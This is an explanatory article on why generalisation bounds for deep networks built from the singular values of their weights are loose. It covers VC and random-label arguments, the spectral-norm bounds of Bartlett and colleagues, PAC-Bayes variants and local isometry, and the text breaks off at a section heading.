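# Generalisation bounds for deep networks from the singular values of their weights, and why they are loose

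## What a generalisation bound says, and what singular values say about a layer

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The standard bounds come from statistical learning theory, which predates deep learning, and they guarantee almost nothing for deep networks. One attempt to fix this is to compute the bound from the trained weights. A network's layers are mostly matrices, and a family of bounds uses the singular values of these matrices, which are the factors by which each matrix stretches space along certain directions.

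### The gap and the guarantee

Suppose someone draws m labelled images from a fixed source, each draw independent of the others, and trains a network on them. The training loss is the network's average loss on those m images. The expected loss is the average it would have over an endless supply of fresh images from the same source. In classification the loss is usually just 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so both averages are error rates. The *generalisation gap* is the difference:

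generalisation gap = expected loss − training loss

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It mislabelled 0.1% of its 55,000 training images and 1.8% of 10,000 test images, a gap of about 1.7 percentage points.

No guarantee can hold for every possible training set, since chance might deliver m unrepresentative images. A *PAC bound* ("probably approximately correct") allows for this. It holds with probability at least 1 − ν over the draw of the m examples, where ν is small, say 0.05. A typical one looks like this:

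expected loss ≤ training loss + √( (C + ln(1/ν)) / 2m )

Here C is a measure of complexity, and bounds differ mainly in which measure they use. For a fixed C, quadrupling the number of training examples m halves the last term.

C is zero for a network that was fixed before anyone looked at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that such a network's error rate on m examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2mε²). Setting exp(−2mε²) equal to ν and solving for ε gives the formula above with C = 0. The same reasoning applies to a held-out test set, where the last term is only 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and ν = 0.05.

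The argument fails on training data because training chooses the network after seeing the examples, and may well choose one whose error on them happens to be unusually low. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes this mistake and the usual remedy, *uniform convergence*, which is a guarantee that holds for every network in a set at once and so covers whichever one training returns. If the set has N networks, the chance that any of them has a training error more than ε below its expected error on new data is at most N·exp(−2mε²), and the same algebra now gives C = ln N.

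A network with p weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take at most 2^(32p) forms. So C is about 22p, and the last term is proportional to √(p/m). Up to constants, that is the textbook bound from which Nagarajan starts. For the digit network above, which has 471,000 parameters, the term comes to about 9.7: an error rate of at most 970%, for a network whose measured error is 1.8%. A bound like this, no better than what anyone knows without it, is *vacuous*. (A bound of 90% on a ten-class problem escapes the definition, but random guessing does as well.)

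When N is infinite, the VC dimension of the architecture can replace ln N, but the resulting bounds are still loose. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the architecture's networks can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy give 26 million as the best known upper limit for the digit network, which was trained on 55,000 images. Since the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, they note that even 72 hidden units make such bounds vacuous on this dataset. With 784 input pixels, 72 units have 56,448 weights, which is already more than the number of training images.

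### What random labels ruled out

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it hard to believe that training can reach only a much smaller set of networks than parameter counts suggest. The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings.

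A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, fitted the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same architecture also fitted the training set perfectly and reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting. Random labels increased training time by only a small factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

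A complexity term that depends only on the architecture, the images and m has the same value in both cases, although the gap was about 90 percentage points in one and 14 in the other. The term must be large enough to bound the 90-point gap, so it is far too large for the 14-point gap. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, call any analysis based solely on counting possible labellings "doomed" for this reason. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs of dimension d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this requires 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

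*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) draws the same conclusion about the smaller set of networks that training can reach. If training can fit random labels perfectly, that set is not simple either. The paper also gives an old example of parameter counting failing in the other direction. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because α can be made large enough for the curve to match any pattern of signs at suitably chosen points.

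The experiment doesn't contradict the classical theorems, which guarantee good generalisation only when the set of networks is simple. It does show that a useful C has to depend on the weights that training produced, and has to be larger after training on random labels than on true ones. Dziugaite and Roy computed a bound with both properties for randomly perturbed networks. It limits the error to 16.1% when the labels are true. With random labels, its complexity term alone is 1.352, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

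### A layer as a stretching of space

A layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, possibly adds a constant vector (the bias), and then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative entry with zero. Any stretching comes from W, and the *singular value decomposition* describes it.

The matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3) maps the circle of radius 1 to an ellipse. It sends the point (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 0), an end of the long axis. It sends (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the first point, to (0, 0.5), an end of the short axis. The singular values of the matrix are half the lengths of these axes, 2 and 0.5. None of the four entries is as large as 2, so one cannot find the maximum stretch just by looking at the entries.

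Every matrix behaves like this. One can always write W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Reading from the right, Vᵀ turns the principal directions of the input onto the coordinate axes, Σ stretches along each axis, and U turns the result into its final position. (In the example U does nothing, because the ellipse already lies along the axes.)

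Two ways of measuring the size of a matrix follow:

- The *spectral norm* is the largest singular value, σ_max. It is the most that W can stretch any vector, and in the example it is 2.
- The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. In the example it is √(4 + 0.25), or about 2.06.

The spectral and Frobenius norms are close here because one direction dominates, but they can differ widely. The identity matrix of size 512 has 512 singular values, all equal to 1, so its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is √512, about 22.6.

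The smallest nonzero singular value, σ_min, is also needed. "Nonzero" matters when a layer reduces dimension. A layer with 784 inputs and 600 outputs must map at least 184 independent directions to zero, whatever its weights, and σ_min is the smallest factor by which it stretches the remaining directions.

### From one layer to the whole network

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs. For a matrix, it is the spectral norm. Adding a bias doesn't change it, because the bias cancels in the difference between two outputs. For the ReLU, it is 1, because setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart.

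When one function follows another, the constants multiply, at worst. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof. If g follows f, then g expands the distance between f(x) and f(y) by at most Lip(g), and f had already expanded the distance between x and y by at most Lip(f). Hence Lip(g after f) ≤ Lip(g)·Lip(f). Going through a ReLU network with L layers in this way, with a factor of 1 for every ReLU, gives

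Lip(network) ≤ σ_max(W₁) · σ_max(W₂) · … · σ_max(W_L)

The right-hand side takes little compute, since a few rounds of repeated multiplication approximate each spectral norm, but it can be a loose upper limit. If the first layer stretches the horizontal axis by 2 and shrinks the vertical by half, and the second does the reverse, the product of the spectral norms is 4. But the two matrices undo each other, so the true constant is 1. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that equality requires each layer's most-stretched output, after the ReLU, to lie exactly along the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend not to line up.

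Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no algorithm does it in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness result to other ways of measuring distance and adds evidence that the running time must rise steeply with the input dimension. The constant can still be bounded from above and below. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the product of spectral norms as the upper bound and evaluates the network on actual data to get a lower bound.

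### Margins and covers

A Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret without knowing how large the network's outputs are. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger but leaves every predicted label the same. The constant can instead be compared with the *margin*, γ, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the scores are 7, 4 and 1, the margin is 3 when the first class is correct, and −3 when the second is correct and the network is therefore wrong. The rescaling also multiplies the margins by 10, so the ratio of Lipschitz constant to margin stays the same.

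When an input shifts by a distance r, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · Lip · r, so an input with a positive margin γ keeps its label under any shift smaller than γ/(√2 · Lip). Margin-based bounds, including the spectral-norm bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, have a complexity term that grows with the Lipschitz constant and shrinks as γ grows. A larger γ can also increase the training-error term, because these bounds count a training example as a full or partial error when its margin is below γ.

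We also need a replacement for ln N, because networks with real-valued weights form an infinite set and the counting argument works only for finite ones. The *covering number* of a set is the number of small balls needed to cover it, so that every member lies close to one of finitely many centres. If nearby members behave almost alike, a guarantee for the centres extends to the whole set with a small additional error. Smaller balls reduce this error, but covering the set then takes more of them, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the balls are cubes, and covering a cube of side 1 with cubes of side 0.1 takes 10 in one dimension, 100 in two and 10^784 in 784.

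Bartlett and colleagues cover the outputs that a set of networks can produce on the training data, while *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers the input space. Its bound relies on networks roughly preserving distances near the training examples. The paper uses γ for the diameter of the covering balls, but below, γ always stands for the margin and h for this *cell diameter*. The paper also bounds the absolute value of the gap, which is slightly stronger than bounding the gap itself.

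### Scale and range

Jia and colleagues call their bound both scale-sensitive and range-sensitive, and call that of Bartlett and colleagues only scale-sensitive. A bound is *scale-sensitive* if it changes when the weights become larger or smaller. It is *range-sensitive* if it depends on how far apart the largest and smallest singular values of each layer are. For example, let A and B be diagonal matrices, where A has singular values 1.1 and 0.9, and B has 1.1 and 0.1. Their largest singular values are equal, but B has the wider range.

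| Quantity | A | B | A with all weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm, σ_max | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Ratio σ_max/σ_min | 1.2 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Largest distance of a singular value from 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.42 | 1.10 | 2.84 |

The number of weights is the same in every case. The spectral norm changes with the doubling but is the same for A and B, even though A turns the unit circle into a near-circle and B flattens it into a narrow ellipse. Two images of different classes that lie a distance of 1 apart along the second axis are still 0.9 apart after A but only 0.1 apart after B, which leaves later layers a much smaller difference for telling them apart. The ratio of the singular values reflects the flattening but does not change with the doubling. Of the quantities in the table, only the distance of the singular values from 1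 increases with both, and Jia and colleagues use a similar quantity.

The Frobenius norm, by contrast, is smaller for B than for A, so the flattening improves a bound that grows with this norm.

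## Bounds built from the largest singular value of each layer

A long-standing bound for a single linear unit depends on the size of its weights and not on their number. If the weight vector has length at most M and every input has length at most B, the generalisation gap is at most of order MB/√m. Extending this bound to a deep network requires choosing how to measure the size of each weight matrix and how to combine the L measurements.

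### Rademacher complexity

Many of these bounds use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. Give each of the m training inputs a random sign εᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Find the function f in the set whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over all draws of the signs:

Rademacher complexity = average over signs of [ max over f of (1/m)·(ε₁f(x₁) + … + ε_m f(x_m)) ]

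The complexity is 0 for a set with only one function, because the signs cancel on average, and 1 for a set that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. Networks that can fit random labels form a set with complexity close to 1, so a useful bound has to restrict the set. Norm-based bounds do this by limiting the norms of the weights.

For the linear unit, the best agreement is M times the length of (ε₁x₁ + … + ε_m x_m)/m. Vectors with random signs partly cancel, so the average length of their sum is at most B√m, which makes the complexity at most MB/√m.

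To get from complexity to error rates, Bartlett and colleagues use the *ramp loss*, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of γ or more, and a straight line in between. With probability at least 1 − ν, every network in the set satisfies

expected error rate ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + 2·(Rademacher complexity of the losses) + 3√( ln(2/ν) / 2m )

The last term is only 1.8 percentage points for 50,000 examples and ν = 0.05. The difficulty lies in the middle term.

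### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of a network with L layers by that of a network with L − 1 layers, and repeated the step until only a linear function remained. Each step has two costs. Removing the layer's weights multiplies the bound by their Frobenius norm, and removing the ReLU multiplies it by 2. Up to a small constant, the result is

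Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^(L−1) · ‖W₁‖_F · … · ‖W_L‖_F · B/√m

The bound does not depend on the width of the layers. For a fixed Frobenius norm, a layer's output matches the random signs best when one unit has all of the norm, so adding units does not improve the match.

The factor 2^(L−1) is an artefact of the proof, and Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) removed it in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. They peel the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. Each step still contributes a factor of 2, but the logarithm turns the L factors into L·ln 2, and scaling the exponential suitably reduces this to about √L. The exact factor is √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1, which is 9.3 for 50 layers, compared with about 560 trillion for 2^49.

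The product of Frobenius norms remains, and it is usually the larger problem. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) illustrates this with layers of rank r whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. No such layer can lengthen a vector, so the Lipschitz constant of the network is at most 1, but each layer's Frobenius norm is √r. With r = 100 and five layers, the product of these norms is 10^5. The bound falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, so m has to be of the order of the square of this product before the bound is informative. That is ten billion examples, while ImageNet has about a million.

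Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that Frobenius norms of 2 in every layer are enough to make the bound grow as 2^L. They also proved a version that does not depend on depth, for networks in which the product of Frobenius norms stays bounded and the product of spectral norms does not become too small. If such a network is very deep, at least one layer must be close to rank one, with a single dominant singular value. Everything after that layer is then nearly a function of one number, so further depth adds little complexity. However, the guaranteed gap in this version shrinks only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Golowich and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption about the norms is restrictive.

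Could one use spectral norms alone? Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound that rules this out for bounds independent of width. If only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity can grow with the square root of the width. Intuitively, a matrix with spectral norm 1 can have hundreds of singular values equal to 1 and so can match the signs along hundreds of directions at once, while a matrix with Frobenius norm 1 has to divide its strength among them. (For more than one layer, their construction needs an activation function that acts on several coordinates together, which the ReLU does not.)

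According to *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others is enough to give a bound that does not depend on width, but the number of examples needed is large. For the simpler class of functions from which the result starts, it is 2 to the power of about B²/ε², where B limits the norm of the weights and ε is the accuracy. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, up to constants and logarithms.

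### The theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Bartlett and colleagues multiply only the spectral norms across layers, and let a second norm enter through a sum. Their theorem covers networks with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and fixed activation functions that map 0 to 0 and have Lipschitz constants ρ₁, …, ρ_L. (For the ReLU, ρ = 1.) It also involves reference matrices M₁, …, M_L, which one must choose before seeing the data. Let n be the largest dimension of any layer, including the input and output, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − ν over m independent examples, every such network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

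error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln(n) / (γm) + √( ln(1/ν) / m ) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R is the *spectral complexity*:

R = ρ₁σ_max(W₁) · … · ρ_Lσ_max(W_L) · [ (b₁/σ_max(W₁))^(2/3) + … + (b_L/σ_max(W_L))^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

Here bᵢ is the *(2,1) norm* of Wᵢ − Mᵢ, which is the sum of the lengths of its rows. Each row of Wᵢ contains the incoming weights of one unit. If Wᵢ has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3) and Mᵢ = 0, the row lengths are 2 and 0.5, so the (2,1) norm is 2.5.

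If every input has length at most B, then ‖X‖ is at most B√m, and the main term becomes B·R·ln(n)/(γ√m). This term has the same form as the bound for a linear unit, with R/γ in place of M.

The reference matrices make the bound smaller for networks whose weights stay close to a known starting point. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity matrix as the reference for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and the zero matrix for AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier.

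The earlier example has five layers of rank 100 with all nonzero singular values equal to 1. If each layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units whose weight vectors are equally long, its (2,1) norm is √1000 · 10, or about 316. The product of spectral norms is 1 and the sum contributes a factor of 5^(3/2), so R is about 3,500. Its square is about 12.5 million, compared with ten billion in the peeling bound. *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives the squared complexity as L³nr for L layers of width n and rank r with unit spectral norms, which is also 12.5 million here.

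That is a large improvement, but 12.5 million is still more than the network's five million weights. The hidden factors are also large. In the version with explicit constants, for networks within norm limits fixed in advance, the main term is 72·ln(2n)·ln(m)·‖X‖·R/(γm). For m = 50,000 images and a width of n = 3,072, the factor 72·ln(2n)·ln(m) is about 6,800.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with one layer. Suppose that the data entering it have total size c, measured like ‖X‖, and that its weights have (2,1) norm at most b. One can write the layer's output on all the data as a weighted average of at most 2n² simple matrices, each of which uses a single weight with a plus or minus sign. A result called Maurey's lemma allows a short approximation to this average. Draw k of the simple matrices at random, in proportion to their weights, and take their plain average. At least one draw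 comes within bc/√k of the true output. There are at most (2n²)^k such averages, so choosing k of about b²c²/ε² gives a cover with balls of radius ε:

ln(covering number of one layer) ≤ (b²c²/ε²) · ln(2n²)

The bound depends on the width only through the logarithm. The number of classes also does not appear in the bound, because the proof covers a whole matrix at once rather than one unit or one class at a time.

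Next, the approximation errors travel forward. If the first layer's output is wrong by ε₁, the second layer can enlarge this error by at most its spectral norm and then adds an error ε₂ of its own. After three ReLU layers, the total error is at most

ε₁·σ_max(W₂)·σ_max(W₃) + ε₂·σ_max(W₃) + ε₃

Each approximation of the first layer needs its own cover of the second, and likewise for later layers, so the sizes of the covers multiply and their logarithms add. The data entering layer i have size at most ‖X‖ times the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers, and the error made at layer i grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. These two products include every layer's spectral norm except that of layer i, so dividing bᵢ by σ_max(Wᵢ) lets the bound be written with P, the product of all the spectral norms.

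The odd exponents come from dividing a total error ε among the layers. Write rᵢ = bᵢ/σ_max(Wᵢ), and let layer i account for a share αᵢ of the error. The logarithm of the whole cover is then proportional to the sum of rᵢ²/αᵢ². Since the shares must add up to 1, this sum is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to rᵢ^(2/3), and its value is then the cube of the sum of the rᵢ^(2/3):

ln(covering number of the network) ≤ ( ‖X‖²·P²·ln(2n²) / ε² ) · ( r₁^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3) )³

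Dudley's entropy integral converts this covering number bound into a bound on Rademacher complexity by combining covers of smaller and smaller radius. The integral uses the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, so the power 3 becomes 3/2. The division by γ appears because the ramp loss and the margin together have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/γ.

The argument so far requires limits on the norms, chosen before training. Bartlett and colleagues remove this requirement by applying the argument to a grid of possible limits and margins and dividing the failure probability ν among the grid points. The final theorem therefore applies to any network that training produces, using its actual norms.

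### Why the margin must be normalised

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that a norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs, because rescaling the last layer changes the margins but not the predictions. This also applies to R. With M = 0, doubling the last layer's weights doubles R, because the last spectral norm doubles while the ratio b_L/σ_max(W_L) stays the same.

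The theorem avoids the problem because it holds for every γ at once. After the doubling, the share of training examples with margin at most 2γ equals the earlier share with margin at most γ, and 2R/2γ equals R/γ, so the bound at 2γ equals the earlier bound at γ. Shrinking the last layer at a fixed γ can make the complexity term as small as desired, but it also raises the share of training examples with margin at most γ, eventually to 100%.

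In the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, the product of spectral norms kept growing during ordinary training after the generalisation gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth.

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the function unchanged. When the reference matrices are zero (M = 0), the bound also stays the same, because P and all the ratios are unchanged. With other reference matrices the bound changes, because the rescaled weights lie at different distances from them.

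### The lower bound and what remains open

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that any bound of this type must include the product of spectral norms. They considered the set of all ReLU networks with one output and at least two units in each hidden layer, restricted only by requiring the product of spectral norms to be at most P. The Rademacher complexity of this set is at least a constant times ‖X‖·P/m. (The paper omits the 1/m from this inequality, though its definition of the complexity implies it.) The proof reduces the problem to linear functions, whose complexity is easy to calculate.

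The product of the norms cannot be replaced by the norm of the product matrix W_L···W₁, which is never larger, because the network applies a ReLU between layers. For example, suppose the first layer sends a number x to (x, −x) and the second adds its two inputs. The product of the two matrices is zero, but with a ReLU between them the network computes |x|.

However, the lower bound contains only P, while the upper bound contains P times the sum over layers. In the example with five layers of rank 100, the sum contributes a factor of about 3,500, and the lower bound doesn't show whether any of that factor is necessary. The lower bound also concerns only the worst networks in a set. It doesn't show that a trained network with a large P has a large gap, or rule out a smaller bound based on a different description of that network.

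The extra factor is clearly superfluous in at least one case. Golowich and colleagues consider a single ReLU unit followed by any number of one-unit layers. If the later weights are all 1, these layers do nothing, because the first output is never negative. The complexity of such a network is of order MB/√m at any depth. But when M = 0, bᵢ is at least σ_max(Wᵢ), so the sum in the spectral complexity is at least L^(3/2). With 25 layers, this makes the bound 125 times larger for the same function. Even if B·P/γ is only 1, the bound becomes vacuous at a depth of about m^(1/3), which is 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

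### The PAC-Bayes route

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar formula without covers. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise in its weights. The complexity term depends on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution of the noisy weights lies from a *prior*, which is a distribution fixed before training. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation τ in every weight, and the prior has its centre at zero, then

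KL = ( ‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F² ) / 2τ²

More noise therefore gives a smaller complexity term, but it also changes the network's outputs more. The proof uses the largest τ for which this change stays within the limit set by the margin.

Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no score by γ/4 or more on any allowed input. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies a new input, the noisy one has a margin below γ/2 there. And if the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin of at most γ. In this way a guarantee for the noisy network becomes one for the original:

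error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√( (KL + ln(6m/ν)) / (m − 1) )

It remains to find out how much noise is too much. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that adding a matrix Uᵢ to each Wᵢ, with σ_max(Uᵢ) at most σ_max(Wᵢ)/L, changes the output by at most

e · B · P · [ σ_max(U₁)/σ_max(W₁) + … + σ_max(U_L)/σ_max(W_L) ]

A disturbance in one layer passes through all the later ones, as in the covering proof. The later layers also contain noise, so each can stretch the disturbance by up to 1 + 1/L times as much as it could without noise, and L such factors multiply to less than e, about 2.72. In a network with five layers, noise of 1% in every layer changes the output by at most 13.6% of BP, the largest output that the spectral norms allow.

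A random Gaussian n × n matrix with standard deviation τ has a spectral norm of roughly τ√n, up to a logarithm. This limits τ to about γ/(L·B·P·√n) times the typical spectral norm of a layer. Substituting that value into the KL divergence gives the theorem, whose complexity term is of order

√( ( B²·L²·n·ln(Ln)·P²·[ ‖W₁‖_F²/σ_max(W₁)² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²/σ_max(W_L)² ] + ln(Lm/ν) ) / (γ²m) )

The best τ depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not depend on them. Neyshabur and colleagues first rescale the layers to have the same spectral norm, which is possible in a ReLU network. They then choose one prior for each point on a grid of possible norms and apply the guarantee to all the priors together.

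### The two formulas compared

For ReLU networks with all reference matrices set to zero, the two complexity terms match as follows, before the common division by √m.

| Part of the term | Covering bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and margin | B/γ | B/γ |
| Product over layers | P | P |
| Second norm of layer i | bᵢ, the sum of the row lengths | ‖Wᵢ‖_F |
| How the ratios to σ_max(Wᵢ) combine | sum of powers 2/3, then power 3/2 | sum of squares, then square root |
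| Explicit dependence on size | only logarithmic | L√n, and a logarithm |
| Total for L identical layers, without B/γ, P and logarithms | L^(3/2)·b/σ_max | L^(3/2)·√n·‖W‖_F/σ_max |

The last row of the table determines which bound is tighter. The sum of n row lengths is at most √n times the Frobenius norm, with equality when all rows are equally long. So the covering bound is never worse, apart from constants and logarithms, and it is better when a few units have much larger weights than the others. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge this. When they wrote the first version of their paper, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues still used the sum of the absolute values of all weights, which can be as large as n‖W‖_F. The PAC-Bayes bound was better than that earlier bound for dense weight matrices, but its remaining advantage is a shorter proof.

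How much either bound improves on parameter counting depends on the spectrum. The VC dimension gives a term of order √(L²n²/m). In the most favourable case, with B·P/γ equal to 1, the PAC-Bayes bound is smaller only if ‖W‖_F²/σ_max² is well below n/L. For five layers of width 1,000, n/L is 200, and layers of rank 100 have a low enough ratio. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve every distance, have the largest possible ratio, n, because all their singular values are equal. Neyshabur and colleagues write that norm-based guarantees can improve on the VC bound only when the weights have some "specific degenerate structure".

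### A unified PAC-Bayes framework

The 2017 proof uses noise that is equally strong in all directions, although a network may be very sensitive to some changes in its weights and insensitive to others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise vary by direction. They describe the network's sensitivity by a matrix A, chosen so that changing the weights by u changes no output by more than the length of Au. They then minimise an upper bound on the KL divergence to get a formula for the best noise, which is weaker in the directions where A is large.

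The gain depends on the choice of A. The simplest choice treats all weights in a layer alike. It is always valid, but it replaces n·ln(Ln) in the older bound with n², because it uses the noise's Frobenius norm, about τn, instead of its spectral norm, about τ√n. For five layers of width 1,000, this makes the complexity term about 11 times larger, ignoring constants. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this version is looser for wide networks.

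Another choice replaces n·ln(Ln) with K, because a network with K outputs responds, to first order, to only K directions of change in each layer's weights at any one input. With ten classes, the term for the same network would be about 29 times smaller than in the 2017 bound. But the proof uses a first-order approximation to the change in output and drops the remainder, so it does not establish the bound for noise of a given finite size. The K directions also differ between inputs, while the condition on the noise has to hold for all inputs together.

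Further versions use the structure of particular architectures. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at many positions, norms of the filter replace those of the much larger weight matrix. For residual networks, σ_max(Wᵢ) + 1 replaces σ_max(Wᵢ). Yi and colleagues take this to explain why residual networks are stable, but the factors still multiply, so the product is 2^L if every spectral norm is 1. In the fully connected versions P is unchanged, so the framework changes the factor that multiplies P but does not remove the exponential growth that P can cause.

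### Where the other singular values enter

In all these bounds, the largest singular value of each layer appears in the product P, while the others enter only through a second norm. If a layer has 100 singular values equal to 1 and one of them falls to 0.01, the Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 9.95. The bound therefore improves by half a percent, although the layer now shrinks inputs along one direction almost to zero.

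The (2,1) norm lies between ‖W‖_F and √n·‖W‖_F, but the singular values don't fully determine it. The matrix with singular values 2 and 0.5 from the earlier example has a (2,1) norm of 2.5. Rotating its output by 45 degrees leaves both singular values unchanged but makes the two rows equally long, which raises the norm to 2.92. The smallest singular value again has no separate role.

The description of the bound as sensitive only to scale fits the case where the reference matrix M is 0 better than it fits the general theorem, which allows other choices of M. Of the two diagonal matrices above, A has singular values 1.1 and 0.9, and B has 1.1 and 0.1. With M = 0, their (2,1) norms are 2.0 and 1.2, so the bound is smaller for B, which flattens space. With M equal to the identity, the norms of the differences are 0.2 and 1.0, so the bound is smaller for A. However, the distance from the identity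 also depends on rotation. A quarter turn of the plane has singular values 1 and 1 and preserves every distance, but it lies 2.83 from the identity, further than B.

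## Local isometry: when a network preserves distances near the training data

The spectral-norm bounds barely change when a layer shrinks its input almost to zero along one direction. Jia and colleagues therefore start from a property that limits shrinking as well as stretching.

### Expansion and contraction

A map T is a *δ-isometry* if it changes the distance between any two inputs x and x′ by at most δ:

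−δ ≤ ‖Tx − Tx′‖ − ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ

The right-hand inequality limits how much T can expand the distance between two inputs, and the left-hand inequality limits how much T can contract it. A rotation has δ = 0. Since δ is a distance, not a percentage, a map with δ = 0.1 can send two inputs 0.05 apart to the same point. If the property holds only for inputs near a training example, T is a *local isometry* there.

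Local isometry, which concerns whether a trained network preserves distances near its training data, is different from *dynamical isometry*. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb, 2025) describes dynamical isometry as a state at the start of training in which the singular values of the network's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, are all close to 1. This keeps gradients from vanishing or exploding as they pass back through the layers.

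### Origin in learning from few examples

*Discriminative Robust Transformation Learning* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) brought δ-isometry into the study of generalisation. Its aim was to learn features for classification from small training sets. A network trained only to separate the classes can do well on the training examples but much worse on new ones, so the paper's objective has two terms. The first, with weight λ, rewards separation between classes, and the second, with weight 1 − λ, penalises any change in the distance between neighbouring training examples of the same class.

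Their theorem divides the input space into cells of diameter h, each with a single label. A training example and a new input in the same cell are at most h apart, so their features are at most h + δ apart. If two training examples are each replaced with a new input from their own cell, the distance between the two features changes by at most 2(h + δ), by the triangle inequality. The loss depends on such distances, so it also changes little. This argument uses only the half of the isometry condition that limits expansion. *Geometry-aware Deep Transform* (2015), a companion paper, contains the full proof and requires the isometry only within each cell.

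In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues embedded two noisy half-moons in 100 dimensions and learned a linear map back to two. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 reduced the generalisation gap from 10.6 to 8.8 but raised the training loss from 1.60 to 1.94. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 0.5, where it reached 98.3%, compared with 92.2% and 91.6% at the two ends. On handwritten digits with 30 training images per digit, their method reached 94.1%, against 92.3% for a method that only separates classes. With 100 images per digit, the two were practically equal. For the digits, however, the paper describes the gap as growing when λ fell, the opposite of what the theorem suggests. The experiments support balancing the two terms, but they are weaker evidence that the method works because it preserves distances.

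The theorem treats the network as an arbitrary function and takes δ as given. In four lemmas, Jia and colleagues set out to calculate δ from the singular values of the weights.

### The value of δ for a linear network

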